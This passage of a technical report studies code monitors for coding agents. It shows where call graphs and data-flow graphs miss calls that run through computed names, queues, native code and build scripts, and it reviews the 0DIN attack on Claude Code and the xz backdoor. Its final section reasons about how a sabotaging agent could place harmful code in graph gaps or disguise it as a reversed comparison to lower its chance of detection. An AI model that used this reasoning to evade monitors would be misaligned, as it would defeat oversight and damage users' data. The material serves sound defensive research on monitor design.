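All three produce the same edge from line 19 to line 20 and the same call edge to `delete_reports`. They also resemble what a trigger detector looks for, because each compares something outside the program with a fixed value and then does something sensitive.

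Real apps contain many such tests. Fratantonio and colleagues found harmless ones used to mark an app as expired, count down to an event or send a text message at a scheduled time. One app displayed "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone's coordinates matched that station in Japan. Difuzer flagged a harmless app that compared the phone's processor type with a stored list and then copied a matching library into the user's data folder. The app was installing the right version of its own code.

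As with GMLLM, even a low false-alarm rate matters because logic bombs are rare. If one program in a thousand contained a logic bomb and the detector caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would produce about four false alarms for each real case, and a rate of 17.2% would produce about 172.

The kind of input a branch tests provides some evidence of whether the code is malicious. Among the triggers that Difuzer flagged, 374 in malicious apps tested the device's model or build, compared with 19 in harmless apps. But a monitor can't reject every test of this kind, since programs need such tests to work on different machines.

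Whether an action is appropriate depends on what the program is for, but the Android detectors don't take a description of the user's task as input. The same problem arises with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. *SkillsMetric* (2026) finds that static analysis is good at detecting structural traces such as suspicious data flows, but can't judge whether an operation suits its context. It recommends a fast static check, then a language model to assess the context, and finally a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect.

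A language-model monitor could help because it can compare the date on line 19 with what the user asked for. A deletion in 2027 needs an explanation if the task was to format a report, but may be correct if the task was to apply a retention policy. To make this comparison, the monitor needs the task description as well as the code, and the graph must connect the test with the action when they are in different functions.

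NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a red-team demonstration in which a dependency acted only when it detected a coding agent's environment.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on 98,380 skills and flagged 4,287. Some were flagged for reading environment variables, which a skill may do for ordinary configuration or to steal passwords and keys. The researchers then ran all the flagged skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of the skills flagged by static analysis.

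The 157 are best read as a minimum, because some of the other 4,130 may also be harmful. Liu and colleagues ran each skill several times with different inputs, but with a limit of 60 seconds, so code that waits for a later date or a particular machine could have stayed inactive in every run.

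## Data and commands that pass between processes

The code that completes a harmful action can also be in a different program from the one under review. Suppose the original `export_report` ends with one more line, which puts the output path into a queue:

```python
    jobs.send("exports", config["out"])
```

`jobs` stands for any client library of a message broker, a program that keeps messages until another program collects them. `delete_reports` moves out of the exporter and into a second program, `worker.py`, which may run on another machine:

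```python
import jobs

def delete_reports(folder):
    print("would delete", folder)

def work():
    while True:
        delete_reports(jobs.receive("exports"))

work()
```

Every export now leads to a deletion. A call-graph tool that reads both files draws these edges:

| Program | Call edges |
|---|---|
| Exporter | `main`→`load_config`, `main`→`export_report`, `export_report`→`write_file`, `export_report`→`jobs.send` |
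| Worker | `work`→`jobs.receive`, `work`→`delete_reports` |

Both graphs are correct, but no edge connects them. A search from `export_report` ends at `jobs.send`, so the monitor reports that the export can't reach the deletion. Measuring graph recall doesn't reveal the problem. Recording the calls in both processes produces the same six edges as the graphs, so recall and precision are both 100%.

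The data-flow graphs also stop at the process boundary. In the exporter, `config["out"]` flows into the argument of `jobs.send`. In the worker, the result of `jobs.receive` flows into `delete_reports`. Neither graph shows that these are the same value.

An operating system gives each process its own memory, so a function in one process can't directly call a function in another and can only send bytes through something else that delivers them. Here the broker connects the two programs because both use the text `"exports"`. A tool that builds its graph from calls and assignments has no rule for linking equal strings in two files. Most tools also work on one language at a time, as Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *POLYFLOW*.

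When two processes exchange data, each can look safe to an analyst who examines it alone. *Detecting Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in Microservice-Structured Web Applications* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a portal that puts text from a user in a queue and an internal service, which users can't reach, that runs the queued text as code. An analysis of the portal finds the untrusted input and an analysis of the internal service finds the dangerous operation, but neither finds both.

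### The main channels

| Channel | What the program's own graph shows | What determines the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocess or shell | a call that starts a command | the command text and the folders where the system looks for programs |
| File or database | a write | any program that opens the same file or table |
| Message queue | a call to a client library | the queue name and the broker's routing rules |
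| Network service | a request to an address | whatever software answers at that address |
| Native extension | a call into a compiled module | the module's source, often in C |
| Build script | usually nothing | the build settings and the files the script reads |

A subprocess call can be easy for a static analysis tool to follow. If the exporter calls `subprocess.run(["python", "cleanup.py", config["out"]])`, the command names a file that the analyst may already have. The tool only needs a rule that treats the list as a command and links it to the top-level code of `cleanup.py`. A shell command is harder to follow because it is a small program in another language, with its own variables and conditions, and it presents the same difficulties as `eval`. Even in the `subprocess.run` example, the machine's settings determine which program `python` starts.

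A program may read a file or database months after another program wrote to it, and the reading program may not exist yet when the monitor does its review. Many databases also support triggers, which run a stored procedure inside the database whenever a program adds or changes a row. An analyst who has only the Python source can see that the program adds a row but can't tell whether this runs any other code.

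A native extension runs in the same process as the code that calls it but is written in a different language. Yang and colleagues adapt an example from Cvxopt, a Python package for optimisation that is partly written in C. A web request reaches a Python function that a decorator has registered with the web framework. The function passes the user's text to C, where a function pointer (a variable that holds the address of a function) leads to an operation that can treat the text as formatting instructions. A tool that analyses Python may not recognise that requests enter at this function, and a tool that analyses C may fail to follow the path through the pointer. Even a tool that analyses both languages and the calls between them would miss the flaw if it failed at either point.

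Build scripts can generate source files, choose which files to compile, and add precompiled code. A graph of the repository therefore describes the build's inputs, which may differ from the finished program.

### Matching senders with receivers

The simplest way to join two graphs is to match the names of their channels:

s sends to channel n, r receives from channel m, and n and m can be the same ⇒ add the edge s → r

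Both names in the example are the constant `"exports"`, so an analyst can add an edge from `export_report` to `work`. The search then continues through `work` and finds `delete_reports`.

Researchers developed this approach for Android in the 2010s because such gaps occur even within a single Android app. An app consists of components, such as screens and background services. One component starts another by giving the system an Intent, a message that either names the target or only describes the action it wants. If the Intent only describes the action, the system chooses a component whose declared filter fits the description. The code contains no direct call from one component to the other.

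*Effective Inter-Component Communication Mapping in Android with Epicc* (Octeau, McDaniel and colleagues, 2013) presented a tool that recovers these links. Epicc reads an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and filters, to find the entry points where messages can arrive. It then works out the possible contents of the Intent at each exit point, where the code sends one. It matches exits with entries and stores both in a database, so it can also link an app to those it analysed earlier. Links between apps matter because two apps can together leak the user's location even if only one has permission to read it and only the other has permission to use the network.

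On 1,200 apps from the Google Play store, Epicc fully described the message at over 93% of the places where an app communicates. This figure doesn't measure recall, the share of real links that the tool found. Octeau and colleagues designed the analysis to be sound only for apps without reflection or native calls, so the gaps these create within each program also affect the analysis of links between programs.

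IccTA, which Li, Bartel and colleagues (2015) present in a paper of the same name, turns each link into ordinary code. It replaces the call that sends an Intent with a call to a generated helper function, which creates the target component and passes the Intent to it. For the exporter, the same idea would replace the `jobs.send` line with `bridge(config["out"])` and add this function:

```python
def bridge(message):
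    delete_reports(message)
```

Only the copy under analysis changes. An ordinary tool can then follow the path without knowing that queues exist.

Li and colleagues tested IccTA on 31 small apps, including 22 they wrote themselves, and measured 96.6% precision and 96.6% recall. It missed one leak because the app built a name by joining several strings. They also tested an approach without matching, which combined the results of FlowDroid, a tool that tracks data within single components, for all components whether or not a link existed. On their own 22 apps, this approach had 70.0% recall and only 27.4% precision.

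Matching on too few details also causes false links. DidFail, another tool in the comparison, raised false alarms on two apps whose messages had the right action but the wrong kind of data for the receiver. Li and colleagues suspect that it compared only the action and category.

The tool also needs a complete list of the functions that can send a message. Samhi, Bartel and colleagues (2020) observe in *RAICC* that Epicc, IccTA and a similar tool, Amandroid, concentrated on the documented communication methods. If an app communicates in some other way, the tool has no exit point to match.

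IccTA reported leaks between components in 8.6% of a collection of malicious apps and 2.2% of 15,000 apps from Google Play. Malware seems to send private data between components more often, but this doesn't show that malware writers do it to escape analysis, because Android apps have to use components and malware often steals data.

### Modelling a shared store

An analyst can add a file or database to the graph as a node, since it has no receiver that waits for a message. Every write becomes an edge into the node, and every read becomes an edge out of it. IccTA handles Android's content providers, which give apps access to shared data, by working out the text address used in each request. Epicc had left out content providers because it could not yet analyse these addresses.

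The number of possible flows depends heavily on how finely the model divides the store. Suppose 20 functions write to a database and 30 read from it, spread evenly over ten tables. If the model uses one node for the whole database, every writer appears to reach every reader, which gives 20 × 30 = 600 possible flows. With one node per table, each node has two writers and three readers, and the total falls to 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Some of those may still be false, for instance because a reader uses only columns that the writer never changes.

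The tool needs to know the table names to use the finer model, so a computed table name causes the same problem as a computed name in a reflective call.

### Services that call each other

Large web applications often consist of microservices, small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. Splitting an application this way replaces function calls inside one program with requests or messages between programs, which removes edges from the application's graph.

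Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Islands*, built Micans, an analysis that restores these edges for Java. Their example has three services and passes a user's password through all of them:

1. The first service calls a method, `foo`, on what looks like a local object. A framework generated the object at run time, and its `foo` sends a web request to the path `/app2/foo`.
2. The second service has a method with a label for the same path, so the framework runs that method when the request arrives. The method puts the data in a message and sends it to an exchange, the broker's sorting point, with the routing key `user.hello`.
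3. The broker has a rule that sends every message whose key matches `user.*` to a queue called `q1`.
4. The third service listens to `q1` and prints the password.

The sending service's code doesn't contain `q1`, so comparing names in the sender and receiver isn't enough. The analysis also has to find the routing rule, which in this example is an object that the third service's code creates for a framework to collect. Micans models that framework too, because otherwise it would miss the rule and the edge that depends on it.

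On ten open-source systems, Micans found 85.53% of the real call edges on average. JackEE and Jasmine, two tools for large single-program Java applications, found 53.85% and 56.02%. In a taint analysis test, Micans also found all 335 data flows, compared with 260 for JackEE and 70 for Jasmine. Some of the improvement of about 30 percentage points in call edges comes from better handling of frameworks inside each service rather than from the links between services.

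Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured this more directly with their tool MScan, which found 59 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 30 microservice applications, with a precision of 71.95%. Without the step that joins the services, MScan missed 54.24%, which corresponds to 32 of the 59. This is a strong sign that the links between services matter for security, although the comparison doesn't count vulnerabilities that both versions missed.

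The same study shows that a joined graph needs information about how the system is configured. A gateway, the program that receives all requests from outside, decides which services a user can reach. MScan uses a language model to read the gateway's settings. When the researchers removed this step, 60.14% of the reports were false, because MScan treated services protected by the gateway as reachable from outside.

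Such settings aren't always available. *Causality and Decision-making*, a 2025 paper on modelling systems and their security, notes that dependencies between microservices change at run time and often have no static configuration. A service may ask a directory for another service's address each time it needs it. The analyst can still list all the services that might answer, but only if somebody knows which ones are running.

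### One graph for two languages

When a program combines Python with C, its graphs need a common form before they can be joined. PolyFlow, a tool by Yang and colleagues, builds such joined graphs for Python with C and for Java with C. It uses Joern to produce a control-flow graph for each function in either language, connects these graphs through the calls within each language, then adds edges where one language calls the other. It finds those cross-language calls from the rules of the foreign-function interface, the mechanism that lets code in one language call code in another.

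The joined graph still has the gaps that reflection, dynamic imports and function pointers leave in each half. Yang and colleagues identified 19 language features that cause such gaps, and Joern did not support 15 of them. PolyFlow uses language models to fill the gaps. For each feature, two models independently look at one function or file and propose missing nodes and edges, and a third, more expensive model decides when they disagree. A new edge may lead to code that contains further gaps, so the process repeats until the graph stops changing.

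PolyFlow then searches for paths that data could take from a source to a sink, and the models check function by function whether the data does take them. On 104 small test programs, the models identified hidden flows with 97.9% precision and 87.3% recall. On 29 real projects, PolyFlow reported 591 paths, of which 454 were correct (76.8% precision). Yang and colleagues don't report recall for the real projects.

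They also switched off parts of the tool to see what each contributed:

| Version | Paths reported | Correct paths | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PolyFlow | 591 | 454 | 76.8% |
| Without filling gaps in the control-flow graph | 433 | 348 | 80.4% |
| Without checking the data flow | 1,429 | 454 | 31.8% |

Without the added edges, the tool lost 106 correct paths, or 23%, even though it still joined the two languages' graphs. Finding cross-language paths therefore requires repairing each language's graph as well as joining the two.

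An average project took almost 13 hours and 2.81 million tokens, which is a lot for routine monitoring. Graphs are useful to a monitor partly because a parser builds them by fixed rules, whatever the code's names and comments suggest. If a language model supplies some of the edges, as in this method, misleading code could influence the graph as well as the monitor that reads it. PolyFlow's tests used ordinary open-source projects, so they don't measure this risk.

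PolyFlow follows only foreign-function interfaces, so it doesn't capture the flow when a Python program starts a C program as a subprocess or when the two communicate through a file.

### Code that arrives from outside

All these methods require the other half of the system to be available. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, demonstrated a case in which it wasn't (*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, 2026). They prepared a repository whose files looked ordinary and asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to get the project running. The agent followed the setup instructions, met an error and ran the command that the error message recommended. That command started a shell script, which fetched a short text from the internet's domain name system and ran it as a command, giving the researchers control of the machine.

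The harmful command was never in the repository, and the owner of the domain record could change the command after a review without editing a file. In this case an outsider prepared the code and the agent was the victim, but the graph would have the same gap if a coding agent had written the script.

A scanner that looks for the harmful command itself would miss the attack, but Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch it. The repository did contain the instruction to fetch a text and run it, so a data-flow graph of the shell script could show a path from a network reply to a command. In the format of Klieber's lists, this would be an entry with the reply as the source and the command as the sink. The tool would have to read shell scripts as well as Python, because a graph of the Python code alone would end where the package starts the script.

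Records made while programs run can reveal what came through such a channel. Microsoft (2026) describes a real campaign against software developers, which its analysts began investigating after noticing suspicious network connections. By comparing these connections with records of which processes had started which others, they traced the activity to malicious repositories, one of which was disguised as a technical test for job applicants. This method doesn't need the source code for the later stages of an attack, but it works only after some of the malicious code has run.

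The harmful code in the xz backdoor was stored in a form that source analysis does not read. xz is a compression tool whose library is part of most Linux systems. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund reported that two recent releases contained a backdoor, which he had found while investigating unusually slow remote logins. Someone had hidden compiled code in binary files that passed as test data. A build script extracted this code and added it to the finished library. Part of that script was in the release archives that Linux distributions download but not in the public repository.

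Even a complete call graph of the library's C source could have lacked a node for the backdoor. An analyst who also analysed the build as a program would have had more evidence, because the build contained a path from a test file into the library, where test data ordinarily has no reason to be. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. A graph of the compiled library could have included the added code, although compiled code is much harder to read.

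The xz release archive contained everything needed to build the backdoor, so a static tool could in principle have traced it. In the 0DIN demonstration, no analysis of the repository could determine what the command would do, because its text was on someone else's server. A graph can still show that the program will execute whatever arrives from outside.

Many legitimate installers download a script and run it, so this behavior by itself is not evidence of sabotage. But when a monitor finds it, the monitor's verdict covers only part of the code that will run. The monitor can request the missing script or leave the decision to whoever controls the program's network access.

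## How much of a program's behaviour extracted graphs miss

To measure a static graph's recall, researchers usually add code that records each function call, run the program's tests, and check what fraction of the recorded caller-callee pairs appear as edges in the graph. They count each pair once.

Recall measured against recorded test runs doesn't account for calls that the tests never make. Suppose `export_report` looks up `delete_reports` by a computed name, but only on Windows. Tests on Linux record only the exporter's three ordinary calls. The static graph contains the same three, so its measured recall is 100% even though it lacks the edge to `delete_reports`.

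The comparison also requires both tools to give a function the same name. When `archive.py` imports `write_file` from `exporter`, one tool may list the function as `archive.write_file` and the other as `exporter.write_file`. The comparison then counts one missing edge and one false edge, although both graphs contain the call.

### PyCG on five small packages

Salis and colleagues measured PyCG's published recall of 69.9% against graphs they drew by hand rather than test runs. They chose five popular packages with fewer than 3,500 lines each, and one researcher spent about ten hours on each package. They then compared the hand-drawn graphs with the output of three call-graph tools and found 90 edges they had missed, out of 2,506 in total.

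That check could only reveal calls that at least one tool had resolved. A call too obscure for both the reader and the tools is missing from the reference graph, so PyCG isn't penalised for missing it. A hand-drawn graph includes code that tests never reach, but it may leave out some of the calls that matter most to a monitor.

One package also raises the average a lot. Recall was 89.7% for a face-detection program that mostly calls functions from external libraries, but between 61.6% and 68.2% for the other four packages, which averaged 65%.

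### PyCG on 50 larger projects

In *DyPyBench*, Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024) tested PyCG on a much larger and more varied set of programs. They took 50 projects from a curated list of Python software, at most one from each application area, and set up the projects' tests so that anyone could run them. The projects contain 681,000 lines of code, and the tests cover 82% of the lines measured. They built dynamic call graphs by recording the calls inside each project, except those the tests make directly.

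PyCG produced graphs for 39 of the 50 projects. It exceeded a six-hour limit on six, ran out of memory on three and crashed on two. For the 39 projects, the static graphs contained 49% of the 6,306 recorded edges. A monitor that relied on PyCG would have no graph for the other 11 projects, which had 3,269 recorded edges. If all of those edges count as missing, the share found falls to about 32%.

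The static graphs did contain 95% of the recorded callers, but this is a weak test. `export_report` appears as a caller as soon as a tool finds its call to `write_file`, whatever else the tool misses in the same function. The weak point was the callees, the functions at the receiving end, of which PyCG found 48.5%. Bouzenia and colleagues looked into the reasons for the missing ones. Their percentages correspond to roughly these numbers, if the share for naming differences refers to missing callees:

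| Recorded callees in the 39 projects | Number | Share of missing callees |
|---|---|---|
| Found by PyCG | 1,810 | – |
| Missing: methods of built-in types | 1,140 | 59% |
| Missing: naming differences | 230 | 12% |
| Missing: other reasons | 560 | 29% |

PyCG doesn't track which variables hold strings or lists, so it can't resolve calls to methods of built-in types, such as `"abc".strip()`, which removes whitespace from the ends of a string. Missing most of these calls is harmless for a monitor, since removing whitespace can't lead to a call to `delete_reports`.

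PyCG finds about 2,040 of 2,600 callees, or 79%, if the missing built-in methods are left out and the naming differences count as matches. This estimate is rough because the researchers identified built-in methods from a list of names, so a project's own method with the same name as a built-in one could be in the wrong row. The estimate also counts functions rather than edges. If 50 functions in a project call `strip`, that is one missing callee but 50 missing edges, so built-in methods may account for more or less than 59% of the missing edges.

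The remaining 560 callees, 15% of all those recorded, give a rough upper limit on how many functions PyCG missed because of reflection, `eval` and similar constructs. The true number is probably lower, because this group also includes calls through `super()`, the standard way for a class to use a method of its parent.

Leaving some built-in methods out of a graph can still hide a call that matters. A program may add functions to a list with `steps.append(delete_reports)` and run everything in the list later. A tool that ignores what `append` does may not record that the list contains `delete_reports`, so it can miss the later call to it. Nothing in this code is computed from text, and a more complete tool could follow it.

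The static graphs had 33,795 callers and the recordings only 2,049. Bouzenia and colleagues attribute the difference to code that the tests did not run, but it seems too large for tests with 82% coverage. The two sets of graphs may therefore differ in scope in a way the paper doesn't describe, which is another reason not to treat the 49% as exact.

### JARVIS, and why paths are harder to find than edges

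To compare their tool JARVIS with PyCG, Huang and colleagues built a reference graph of the calls in six applications. They recorded the calls made when the applications' tests ran, then read the application code to add calls that the tests had missed. This took six person-months and produced a graph with 20,085 edges.

They measured recall and precision for three kinds of graph:

| Graph | PyCG recall | JARVIS recall | PyCG precision | JARVIS precision |
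|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions in the application | 76% | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Application functions reachable from its starting points | 61% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, including libraries | 48% | 60% | 19% | 35% |

PyCG could not finish analysing the applications together with their libraries, so its figures in the last row come from a version that stopped after one pass.

The first row makes the tools look best, but it is the least relevant to a monitor, which has to follow calls from a particular function. When the researchers counted only what a tool could reach from the starting points, a missing edge also removed the calls that came after it. For furl, a library for handling web addresses, JARVIS found 63% of the edges among all functions but only 31% when it had to reach them from the starting points.

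A simple model shows why. If a tool finds each edge with probability r, and misses are independent, the probability that it finds every edge on a path of k calls is

rᵏ

With r = 82%, the tool finds a complete three-call path 55% of the time and a complete five-call path 37% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real misses are not independent and several paths may connect two functions. But they show that a graph with most of the edges can still often be wrong about whether one function can reach another.

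JARVIS improved on PyCG mainly by handling built-in types and `with` statements, such as the one in the exporter's `write_file`. Huang and colleagues attribute most of its remaining misses to functions stored in lists, tuples and dictionaries, and to calls into compiled libraries. Yet JARVIS found every call in their 12 small test programs for dictionaries, and its graphs were sound for 134 of 138 small programs overall. Results on such small programs are evidently a poor guide to recall on real applications.

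### JavaScript: tracing each missing edge to its cause

The Python studies leave the share of dynamic constructs uncertain because nobody determined the cause of every missing edge. Chakraborty and colleagues did this for JavaScript in 2022, with an automatic method that also records where functions travel as values. Applied to the exporter with the lookup `globals()[action + "_reports"]`, the method would work like this:

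1. While the program runs, a recorder logs the creation of `delete_reports`, its storage under a top-level name, the lookup that reads it back, and the call.
2. The software starts from the missing call and goes backwards through the log to reconstruct each of these steps.
3. It checks whether the static analysis has a matching link for each step. Here the link from the stored function to the lookup is missing.
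4. It assigns a cause according to the kind of step, in this case a lookup with a computed name.

If `delete_reports` returned another function and the program called that function too, the static graph would also lack the second call. The software would attribute both missing calls to the same cause, because the analysis could have followed the returned function if it had found the first call.

The researchers ran the method on ten versions of a to-do-list application, most built with different web frameworks. Their tests executed at least 97% of the application's own statements in nine of the ten. They built the static graphs with two variants of one algorithm. The "pessimistic" variant tracks function values from one function to another only in limited cases, so it can easily lose track of a function passed as an argument. The "optimistic" variant tracks them everywhere.

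| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at first | 35% | 71% |
| Recall after adding models of library functions | 37% | 76% |
| Main cause of the remaining misses | functions passed as arguments or returned (74%) | lookups with computed names (70%) |

Both variants analysed the same programs, so the share of misses due to dynamic constructs depends on the tool as well as the code. A crude tool misses so many ordinary calls that computed names account for only a small share of its misses. Dynamic calls make up most of the misses that remain once a better tool finds the ordinary ones.

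In the first measurement, 24% of the edges missing from the optimistic variant were calls to standard library functions that the tool had no model for. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote basic models for many of these functions, which produced the gain of five percentage points.

Computed names are unlikely to have such a quick remedy. The researchers examined where the names came from in the lookups that caused missing edges:

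| Source of the name | Share |
|---|---|
| A loop over all the properties of an object | 31% |
| An argument passed to the function | 28% |
| Joined strings | 14% |
| A variable from a surrounding function | 12% |
| A property of another object | 12% |

A recent technique for joined strings works when the name begins or ends with a constant, as in `action + "_reports"`. Only 4% of the names had this form, so it would have helped very little. Names passed as arguments are more common, and resolving them requires tracing strings through several functions.

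The published recall also depends on what the researchers count. When they calculated recall for each call site and averaged the results, both variants scored above 80%, even though the pessimistic one found barely a third of the edges. A monitor that searches for paths needs the recall for edges. High recall can also come with a nearly useless graph. For the version built with React, the optimistic variant had very high recall, but fewer than 5% of its edges appeared in the recordings.

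Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim that their percentages apply to other JavaScript programs. They also tried the method on a larger application, Juice Shop, but could record it only while it loaded. The recording covered 36% of its statements, and the method could not determine the cause of 27% of the missing edges.

Sui and colleagues' 2020 work on Java partly inspired the study. They too compared static graphs with recorded runs, and they marked reflective operations while the programs ran to determine which language features caused the misses. In 2025 tests of Micans on Java microservices, the two older tools found only a little over half of the real call edges.

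### Android: missing methods rather than missing edges

The largest of these comparisons, *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024), ran 13 static analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps collected in 2023. It also ran each app for five minutes with random taps and other inputs, recorded which methods started, and counted how many of those methods were missing from each tool's call graph.

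The tools missed 61% of the executed methods on average, even though counting methods is more lenient than counting edges, since a graph can contain a method and still lack one of the calls to it. Samhi and colleagues report that every tool missed at least 40% of the methods, but they also report a best recall of 67%, which would mean that one tool missed only 33%. These figures come from the 126 apps that every tool could analyse. Those apps were probably among the simplest, because the tools on average finished only 58% of the 1,000 apps within an hour.

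The random inputs reached only 8% of an app's methods on average, so Samhi and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound. It is a lower bound on the number of missed methods, but not necessarily on the percentage. Five minutes of random input probably run a lot of start-up code, which Android and other frameworks call in ways that the tools handle badly. Eight of the ten most frequently missed methods were constructors or initialisers, which prepare a class or an object for use. A longer and more varied test might have reached code that the tools handle better.

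Many of the missing methods had no visible caller in the app. For instance, when an app calls `execute` on a background task, Android later runs the task's `doInBackground` method. As with Java's `Thread.start`, a tool needs a model of each such rule, including those of Flutter, Unity and other app frameworks. An existing list of 19,510 possible Android callbacks, meant to solve this problem, contained only 379 of the 1,082,265 methods the researchers had recorded.

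Some gaps had much simpler causes. Seven of the 13 tools read only an app's first code file, even when the app had several. The choice of starting points also caused gaps. One tool, SootFX, searched only from threads and missed nearly everything.

Samhi and colleagues don't report what share of the missing methods was due to reflection. One of their tools, DroidRA, extends the data-flow tool FlowDroid by resolving reflective calls, so comparing the two gives a hint. With the most precise graph algorithm, DroidRA missed 243,570 methods, 1.6% fewer than FlowDroid's 247,577. With the simplest algorithm, DroidRA missed slightly more than FlowDroid. Reflection may therefore be a minor cause in these apps, or DroidRA may fail to resolve most of it.

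Some of the misses that the researchers attribute to frameworks could be due to reflection, because the recording includes when a method starts but not the targets of reflective calls. A method that the app called only by reflection would therefore seem to have no caller in the app, just like one called by Android.

### Dynamic constructs and unfinished tools

Much of what these tools miss is ordinary code that a more complete tool could handle. This includes the string methods and `with` statements in Python, the library functions in JavaScript, and the code files in Android apps that the tools don't read. Adding support for such code is tedious, and new frameworks keep adding to the work, but it doesn't require guessing what a string contains. For PyCG, known gaps of this kind, together with naming differences, account for roughly 70% of the missing callees.

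Dynamic constructs caused most of the missed calls only in the optimistic JavaScript graphs, where computed names and code created from text together accounted for 80% of the misses. These graphs had 76% recall, so the two constructs caused them to miss roughly a fifth of all recorded calls. This figure can't be applied to Python, because the two languages use computed names differently and the JavaScript tests covered only versions of a single small application.

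An improved tool could resolve a lookup with a constant name, but not one whose name comes from `report.json`. Better tracking of names through arguments and loops would probably eliminate some of the 80%, but none of the studies measured how much.

Most of these measurements are several years old. PyCG's own figures date from 2021, and DyPyBench uses versions of its projects from January 2023. The measurements describe specific versions of each tool, so a monitor's developers would need to repeat them on the tool they use. However, more recent work suggests that large gaps remain. In 2026, PolyFlow still had to repair Joern's graphs to find many of its data paths.

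### Why an average over honest code doesn't carry over

Graph recall is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of different kinds of call in the test programs, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of each kind that the tool finds, then

graph recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose 97% of the recorded calls are ordinary and 3% use computed names, and a tool finds 80% of the ordinary calls but none of the others. Its recall is 0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 0% = 77.6%. If the developers improve the tool so that it finds 86% of the ordinary calls, recall rises to 83.4%. This helps most users, but both versions miss the call from an `export_report` function that looks up `delete_reports` by a computed name.

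The weights in these studies reflect the habits of programmers who had no reason to care what a call-graph tool can resolve. An author who wants to keep one call out of the graph can write it as the kind with the lowest r in the list, so for that call the lowest r matters rather than the average. A low average can also overstate the risk. PyCG's 49% would matter little to a monitor if all the missing edges led to string methods.

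The published causes of missing edges don't give the r values either. Computed names caused 70% of the misses in the optimistic JavaScript graphs, but calculating what share of calls through computed names the tool missed would also require counting the ones it found. Even then, the result would describe the computed names that honest programmers write, many of which may be easier to resolve than those a hostile author could choose.

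The Android study includes one test on malware, a program called Scylla. It uses the system's job scheduler to start its harmful code under certain conditions, so the app contains no direct call to that code. Samhi and colleagues ran their 13 tools on Scylla, and only four produced a call graph that reached the point where the harmful code starts. One sample is too few for a recall figure, and the scheduler is an ordinary Android feature that a tool could model. But a monitor that used one of the other nine graphs to select code for review could have missed the harmful code, whatever the tool's average recall.

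## Whether a capable saboteur would choose these constructs

A coding agent trying to make `export_report` trigger a deletion can write the code in several ways. It can call `delete_reports` by name, and any call graph will contain the edge. It can use one of the constructs from the previous sections, so that the graph lacks the edge or doesn't show when the program follows it. It can also write code that deletes the wrong reports but looks like a correct solution to the assigned task. How much a graph-augmented monitor protects against sabotage depends heavily on which of these a capable agent would choose.

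### How selection lowers the detection rate

Let h be the share of sabotage attempts that go through a gap in the graph. Let v be the monitor's detection rate for attempts outside the gaps and u its rate for attempts inside them. Then

overall detection rate = (1 − h)v + hu

Suppose that v is 95% and u is 40%. These numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Share of sabotage in gaps (h) | Overall detection rate |
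|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 89.5% |
| 25% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 40% |

The monitor is the same in every row, and only the saboteur's behaviour changes. A developer who tests the monitor on a collection with h = 10% would measure 89.5%. If a deployed agent then puts all its sabotage into gaps, the real rate is 40%. The test overstates detection by

(h in use − h in the test) × (v − u)

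which in this case is 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 percentage points. The overstatement disappears if the test has the same mixture as real use, or if the monitor does equally well inside and outside the gaps.

The main reason to expect a capable saboteur to use these constructs is that an agent that knows the monitor can deliberately put sabotage in the graph's gaps. An author who knows nothing about the monitor would do so only by habit or accident. The agent would need to know that the monitor relies on a graph and roughly what the graph leaves out. What the graph leaves out is often public, because careful developers list their tools' limits, as Salis and colleagues do for PyCG. Operators can try to keep the monitor's reliance on a graph secret, but they can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

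The 40% may also be too optimistic because u, like graph recall, is an average. If the 40% is the average of 47.5% in each of four kinds of gap and 10% in the fifth, an informed agent would use the fifth.

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) measured how much an author can gain by adapting to a detector. Their software rewrote malicious Python packages without changing their behavior and searched for the versions that a detector scored as least suspicious. The rewritten packages got past several existing detectors 87.42% of the time. These detectors were scanners and classifiers rather than language models with graphs, so the figure doesn't transfer to a graph-augmented monitor. The search also needed repeated access to the detector's scores, which an operator doesn't have to give a coding agent. Still, a detector's results on existing malware were a poor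 guide to its results against an author who adapts.

### Sabotage that the graph shows in full

A saboteur also has good reasons to avoid these constructs. An incomplete graph doesn't hide the source text, and a line such as `exec(config["step"])` looks odd in a task about formatting reports. Provided the monitor gets to read that line, it may examine it more closely than an ordinary function call, and u could turn out higher than v.

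A plausible logic error attracts less attention. Suppose the user asks for a function that deletes reports once they are older than a retention period, and the agent writes this:

```python
def clean_up(folder, age, config):
    if age < config["keep_days"]:
        delete_reports(folder)
```

The comparison is reversed, so the function deletes recent reports and keeps old ones. Nothing is missing from the graphs. The call graph has an edge from `clean_up` to `delete_reports`, the program dependence graph links the deletion to the test, and the data-flow graph links both `age` and the settings to that test. A correct version with `>` would produce the same edges. The two versions differ only by one character in one node's label, and the monitor has to compare that label with the user's request to notice the error.

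Programmers often reverse a comparison by accident, so a reviewer who finds a reversed one may correct the line without suspecting the agent. Code that decodes text and runs it is harder to explain as an accident.

An informed saboteur would choose the option with the lowest detection rate. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how this affects the value of repairing a graph.

| Situation | Direct call | Logic error | Gap | Rate the saboteur faces |
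|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic errors are hardest to detect | 98% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The same, with the gaps repaired | 98% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
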